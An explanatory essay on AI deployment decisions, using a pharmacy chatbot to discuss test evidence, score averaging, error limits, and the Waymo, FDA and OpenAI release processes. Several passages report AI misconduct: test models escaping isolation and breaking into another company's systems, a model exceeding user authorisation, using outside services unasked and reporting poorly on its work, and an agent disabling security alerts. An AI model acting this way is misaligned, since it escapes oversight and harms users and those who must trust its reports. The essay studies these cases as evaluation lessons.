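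The best estimate is over the limit, so more testing of the same version would probably just confirm the problem, although the low ends of the two ranges, 10 and 18, add up to only 28 and the assistant could be within the limit. Delaying for more evidence makes sense when the best estimate is comfortably below the limit and only the upper bound is above it, as with the ordinary conversations. Restricting the use makes sense when most of the harm comes from parts that engineers can isolate, as they can here with the high-risk questions and the outages. If serious errors were scattered through every kind of question and nobody knew how to fix them, the managers would have to refuse outright. Instead, they turn down this version, ask the engineers to isolate the two dangerous parts, and order a larger sample of ordinary conversations.

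### Why one average score misleads

The supplier might instead offer the managers a single overall score. The assistant made no serious errors in 2,500 ordinary conversations and got 186 of the 200 hand-written cases right, so its pass rates are 100% and 93%, which average 96.5%. A rival that passed 93% of the ordinary conversations and 100% of the hand-written cases would have the same average. But the rival would make a serious error in about 6,900 of the month's 99,000 ordinary conversations, while the upper bound for the pharmacy's assistant is 119 such conversations.

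The average can also change when the assistant doesn't. If the pharmacists wrote 200 harder cases next year and the assistant failed 40 of them, its average would fall to 90% with no change in what customers experience. Weighting the two pass rates differently wouldn't help, because the hand-written cases have no known relation to the traffic.

Good scores in several areas can also hide a disqualifying fault in another. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes a readiness index intended to prevent this. The index combines four scores from 0 to 100, which rate an AI agent's behaviour in tests, the instructions and information it works with, its compliance with rules, and its owner's control over it. It uses a geometric mean (with equal weights, the fourth root of the scores' product), which penalises a low score more than an ordinary average does. For scores of 95, 95,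 95 and 40, the ordinary average is 81 and the geometric mean is 77.

Even a score of 77 looks respectable, so Bousetouane adds *hard blocks*. A critical safety failure, for instance, caps the index just below the level needed for a favourable verdict. Missing evidence in a required area also blocks the release. These rules are sensible, and a team could adopt them without the index.

The index itself is more doubtful. Bousetouane is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, whose software calculates the index, and used the same software to test whether agents with low scores failed more often on unseen traps. The results are evidence of how agents handle traps, which may differ from how they handle customers. The behaviour score also covers hostile and expected conditions together, so a reader who sees only that score still can't tell the pharmacy's assistant from its rival.

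### When the two kinds of evidence disagree

If the managers keep the two kinds of result apart, they can get four combinations:

| Representative evidence | Challenge evidence | Likely situation | Usual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | No known reason to refuse | Deploy, starting small |
| Good | Bad | Failures are rare but may be grave | Repair or wall off the dangerous part |
| Bad | Good | A common fault that nobody wrote a case for | Refuse until engineers repair it |
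| Bad | Bad | The system isn't up to the task | Refuse, or find a much narrower use |

When only the challenge results are bad, the managers need to know how much harm the failure does, how often customers will encounter it, and whether someone could cause it deliberately. Even if the overall failure rate is good and the brand-name confusion affects only one customer a month, the engineers should block that answer, which they can do in an afternoon. If the failure were a clumsy reply to a question about eleven medicines, the managers could reasonably launch and fix it later. If an attacker can trigger a failure, its rarity in honest traffic should not reassure them.

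A system can do well on challenge cases and badly on representative ones. People find this result harder to accept, because they expect a system that handles emergencies to handle refills. Suppose the assistant tells customers to take a weekly tablet every day. The pharmacists wrote 200 challenge cases about overdoses, similar drug names and dangerous combinations, but none involved a weekly tablet. A random sample would reveal the mistake if enough customers took such tablets. The managers should believe the sample, and the pharmacists should add weekly tablets to the challenge set.

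If a system does well on both representative and challenge tests, the people deciding whether to deploy it should check how the testers got those results, because the challenge cases may have become too easy, as OpenAI's extremism prompts did.

Even bad results on both representative and challenge tests don't always rule a system out, since the alternative may be worse. A hospital with no radiologist on duty at night might do better with a mediocre X-ray program than with nobody looking at the images until morning. Someone should measure how patients fare without the program instead of assuming they fare badly.

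### One expected cost, or gates

The tolerance of 50 errors and the ban on disclosures are both limits, and no amount of good service makes up for breaking either one. The managers could instead assign a value to every outcome, add up the values, and launch if the total is positive.

Suppose each conversation saves staff and customers £1 worth of time, so a month's traffic saves £100,000. If a serious error does £1,000 of harm on average, 60 errors cost £60,000 and the assistant is worth launching. At £5,000 each, the errors cost £300,000, which is more than the assistant saves. It breaks even when the average harm per serious error is about £1,670.

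There are good reasons to weigh errors against the service's benefits instead of setting a fixed limit. A limit of 50 serious errors a month treats 49 and 51 as different, although customers would never notice. It also ignores the people who guess at a dose because the telephone line is busy. And anyone who sets the limit at 50 instead of 40 has already decided that the service is worth ten more serious errors a month, so they might as well state how they weigh an error against the benefits.

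Limits on errors alone can also favour a system that hardly does anything. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, compare a system that correctly completes 20% of requests at a cost of 1 cent each with another that completes 90% at 10 cents each. If a correct completion is worth a dollar, the net value per request is 19 cents for the first system and 80 cents for the second. (Dividing value by cost would give 20 and 9, and pick the wrong one.)

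Yet Abbas and colleagues don't put a price on everything. They price harms that have an agreed unit, such as a refund issued in error, and keep severe ones, such as a dangerous clinical mistake or the disclosure of sensitive data, out of the sum. Their rule is to choose the system with the highest

net value = *U* − λ · (running costs + Σ *p*ₖ · *L*ₖ),

subject to *p*ₖ ≤ εₖ for every critical kind of failure.

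Here *U* is the expected value of correctly completed requests, *p*ₖ is the probability of failure type *k*, *L*ₖ is the harm it does, and λ converts cost into the same units as value. Running costs include retries and human review. The sum includes only harms that are weighed against value, and each severe harm has its own limit, εₖ. A system that exceeds any of these limits is unfit to deploy, however high its net value.

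One reason to prefer limits for severe harms is that putting a price on errors lets one group's convenience offset another group's injuries. At £5,000 an error, the pharmacy's assistant isn't worth launching. If the chain discovered that each conversation saved £4 of time instead of £1, the same 60 errors would become acceptable, although they would hurt people just as much. The estimates are also least reliable for the most severe harms. If the rate of a fatal error could be ten times higher than the best guess, so could its expected cost, and a manager could get almost any answer by choosing a figure within that range.

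The company deploying the system also has an interest in the result. It can make a launch look better by counting only the compensation it would have to pay or by assuming a low price for an injury. Abbas and colleagues want *L*ₖ to include the harm to everyone affected. They also want outsiders to have a say in the numbers, which the company should publish with its reasons. Gates don't remove this conflict of interest, because the company can choose a loose limit as easily as a low price. But a customer can understand and dispute "at most 50 serious errors a month" much more easily than a value of λ.

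The paper is conceptual and tests none of this on a working system, but its ordering seems the most defensible for the pharmacy. The managers can first apply the limits on disclosures and serious errors, then use costs to choose among the versions that pass. For example, they can use costs to decide how readily the assistant should hand over a harmless question.

A limit is of little use if no feasible test could show whether the system meets it. When a harm is too rare to test for, Kaur recommends that developers say so openly and name the other evidence they rely on.

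### How Waymo, the FDA and OpenAI decide

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Waymo employees, lists the company's twelve criteria for approving new driving software. Several use challenge evidence. For one, engineers stage conflicts that another road user starts, such as a car cutting in, and compare the software with a model of an alert, sober driver. The software must reach a separate minimum score in each group of scenarios. For another, they check how well the software handles foreseeable situations that could cause severe injuries, and how often they still discover new ones. If they often do, their list is probably far from complete.

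For representative evidence, Waymo uses real driving and simulation to predict the number of collisions per million miles at each level of severity, and compares the prediction with a human benchmark. Other criteria cover cybersecurity, traffic rules, and stops that block other vehicles, and some require only that engineers have finished a specified safety process.

Waymo doesn't average its release criteria into a score. Favarò and colleagues explain that no criterion formally overrides the others, though a single event has blocked a whole deployment. The owner of each method reports on the release, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and Waymo's Safety Board decides. The board also approves the targets before each round of tests. This process leaves room for judgement about evidence that doesn't fit a formula, but the paper doesn't include the targets, so outsiders can't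 check whether a release met them. A list of criteria also can't guarantee that anyone will test the right case. Waymo's list already included stranded cars in May 2025, seven months before the San Francisco power cut left its taxis waiting at dark junctions.

The FDA's approach differs in that an outside body makes the decision and manufacturers have to show results for separate groups of patients. The regulation behind the FDA guidance described earlier is binding for some of the software the guidance covers, including programs that mark possible breast cancers and lung nodules. It requires evidence that the software helps clinicians read images better. The test set must also contain enough cases from each important group to give an estimate of performance and a confidence interval for that group. Groups may be defined, for instance, by patients' other illnesses or by how a machine took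 the image.

A high overall sensitivity can hide poor performance in a subgroup. Suppose a program finds 360 of 400 cancers, or 90%, but only 12 of the 20 in patients with implants, or 60%, with a confidence interval from 36% to 81%. Under the guidance, subgroups need not be large enough to give statistically significant results unless the manufacturer makes a claim about them, so the FDA may have to decide with intervals this wide. The manufacturer plans and pays for the study, but it should set the criteria for success beforehand, and the FDA encourages it to submit the plan for comment before starting. A draft guidance for AI devices in general also refers to subgroup results and repeatability, according to the law firm Fenwick's summary, *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*. The FDA lists that draft among the guidances it still plans to finalize.

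The pharmacy's managers could easily overlook such a group. Suppose 2% of ordinary conversations are with people on dialysis. A sample of 12,000 conversations with no errors would include about 240 with these patients, and the upper bound on their error rate would be 1.2%, fifty times the bound for customers as a whole. Abbas and colleagues argue that a limit on severe harm should hold for each affected group as well as on average. To show that it holds for dialysis patients, the testers would have to sample them separately.

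OpenAI's process changed a good deal during 2026. Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI now considers this framework outdated and is rewriting it.

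OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by the company's own staff, and another before public release. In July, models under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, so a review just before public release would have come too late. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model. As the model gains more access, OpenAI has to rely more on the model's behaviour and the controls around it.

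OpenAI has also begun to write *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about the risk a system poses. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an aspiration because the company can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. The evidence is both challenge and representative. The safety report for GPT-6 Astra included hard prompts and attack tests as well as a Deployment Simulation of staff traffic, and OpenAI wants adversarial audits to become a core part of its safety cases.

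In September 2026 OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, whose results were mixed. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, it was better than earlier models at continuing a task when it met an obstacle, but it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what the user had authorised and for reporting what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes used outside services without asking, even when that could be unsafe. A score that averaged persistence and restraint might have shown no decline. Persistence may also make overstepping more likely, because a model that keeps trying has more chances to exceed what the user authorised.

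Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (2026) described the decision as a delay, while other reporters wrote that OpenAI had scrapped the release. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for holding the model back but objects to a private company deciding whether its own potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The same people could have decided the other way on the same evidence. OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside organisations extensive access to its models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The organisations will publish reports, which should make a bad decision harder to hide, but the arrangement, as ITPro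 describes it, doesn't give them a veto like the FDA's.

### The pharmacy's second decision

The pharmacy's engineers add a separate program that reads each message first and sends high-risk questions straight to the duty pharmacist. They also make the assistant stop giving advice whenever a database lookup fails, and they remove its access to other customers' records. The server now refuses every direct request for those records, which is far better evidence that the assistant meets the gate on disclosures than another 20 attack campaigns would have been.

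The program that reads the messages misses 5% of high-risk questions, so about 50 a month still reach the assistant. The engineers haven't changed how it answers them, and the earlier result of 10 errors in 500 still applies. For the other two sources of error, the testers have new results:

| Source of serious errors | Conversations a month | Test result | Upper bound on errors a month |
|---|---|---|---|
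| High-risk questions that slip through | 50 | 10 errors in 500 | 2 |
| Database failures | 500 | 0 errors in 300 | 5 |
| Routine conversations | 99,000 | 0 errors in 12,000 | 25 |
| Total | | | 32 |

The total is below 50, so this version passes.

Most of the work went into the last sample, which took the pharmacists 600 hours. With 6,000 conversations and no errors, the bound for routine questions would have been 49 and the total 56, which is too high to pass. About 6,900 conversations would have been just enough if none had contained an error, but a single error would have failed the assistant. With 12,000, the assistant would still have passed with one error, at a total of about 46.

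The managers can claim only 85% confidence in the total of 32, and only if they take the 5% of missed questions as known. Each of the three bounds has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 15%. For 95% confidence in the total, they would need to calculate each bound at about 98.3% confidence. The total would then be 42, which is still a pass.

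The weakest assumption is that the missed questions are no harder than the rest. The program will tend to miss vague messages, as the keyword search did, and the assistant may also handle those badly. But the total could rise by 18 errors before reaching the limit, which would mean the assistant got 20 of the 50 missed questions (40%) seriously wrong.

Imperfect grading matters more. If the pharmacists notice only 80% of serious errors, the total of 32 becomes 40, and the stricter total of 42 becomes 53, which is over the limit. The managers should have decided beforehand which of these calculations would count. The assistant passes under the rule they did set, which uses 95% confidence in each bound, but the margin is too small to justify opening it to everyone on the first day.

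They have approved a narrower product than they first proposed, one that answers routine questions and passes emergencies to a person. The pharmacist will receive about 950 high-risk conversations a month, which will take about 80 hours at five minutes each, and needless handovers could double that. If the chain later removes the night pharmacist to save money, the approval no longer holds, because the bound of 2 errors depends on someone being there to answer.

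### Releasing in stages

Approval can come with limits on deployment. Waymo's board also decides how a release goes out. Favarò and colleagues describe a cap on the total miles the fleet may drive, limits on how those miles are spread among cities, and a gradual rollout to the cars. The board can also exclude conditions where the software is less proven, such as denser fog. These limits reduce the number of people exposed to a hidden fault before someone notices it.

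Suppose the pharmacy chain opens the assistant to 2% of its customers for the first month. That gives about 2,000 conversations, and pharmacists can grade all of them in 100 hours. The chain keeps its old chat service running so that customers can still get help if it switches the assistant off.

The managers need to decide in advance what would make them switch the assistant off, as with the tolerance. They would do so immediately if it disclosed someone else's record. For serious errors, they have to allow for luck, because an assistant exactly at the tolerated rate of 0.05% would make an average of one error a month in 2,000 conversations. If they stopped at the first error in a month, they would stop such an assistant 63% of the time. If they stopped at the third, they would stop it 8% of the time, and they would stop one with four times the tolerated rate 76% of the time. They should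 use the count only to decide when to end the trial, and should still investigate every serious error on the day they find it and repair the cause.

Early use often reveals things that nobody thought to test. During internal use at OpenAI, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. The agent took this to cover monitoring notifications too, and disabled security alerts. A tester probably wouldn't have thought to write that case. The pharmacy's first month will show what people type at midnight and how they react when the assistant asks for a child's weight. It will also test the figures that went into the calculation. The managers expect about 20 high-risk conversations among the 2,000, and if they see 60, their estimate of the pharmacist's workload is far too low.

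A month with no errors in 2,000 conversations still leaves an upper bound of 0.15% on the failure rate. That is three times the tolerance and much weaker than the bound from the 12,000 conversations graded before launch. OpenAI similarly warns that rare failures may take a long time to appear in its own monitoring, and that its monitors miss some misbehaviour.

Safeguards also hide evidence. When OpenAI's systems block an action, the company can't see what the model would have done next. Similarly, the pharmacy's new program stops the assistant from answering most high-risk questions, so the managers can't see how well it would answer them. If they hope to let it answer these questions one day, they can have it write drafts that only a pharmacist sees and grades.

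A small launch is an especially poor test of anything that depends on scale. If the assistant also needlessly hands over 1% of routine questions, the duty pharmacist will get about 40 conversations in the first month, little more than one a day. At full scale, the pharmacist will get about 65 a day, and several may arrive at once, as the Waymo cars' requests for help did in the San Francisco blackout. Before each increase in the number of customers, the pharmacy should run its drill with invented emergencies at the volume it expects next.
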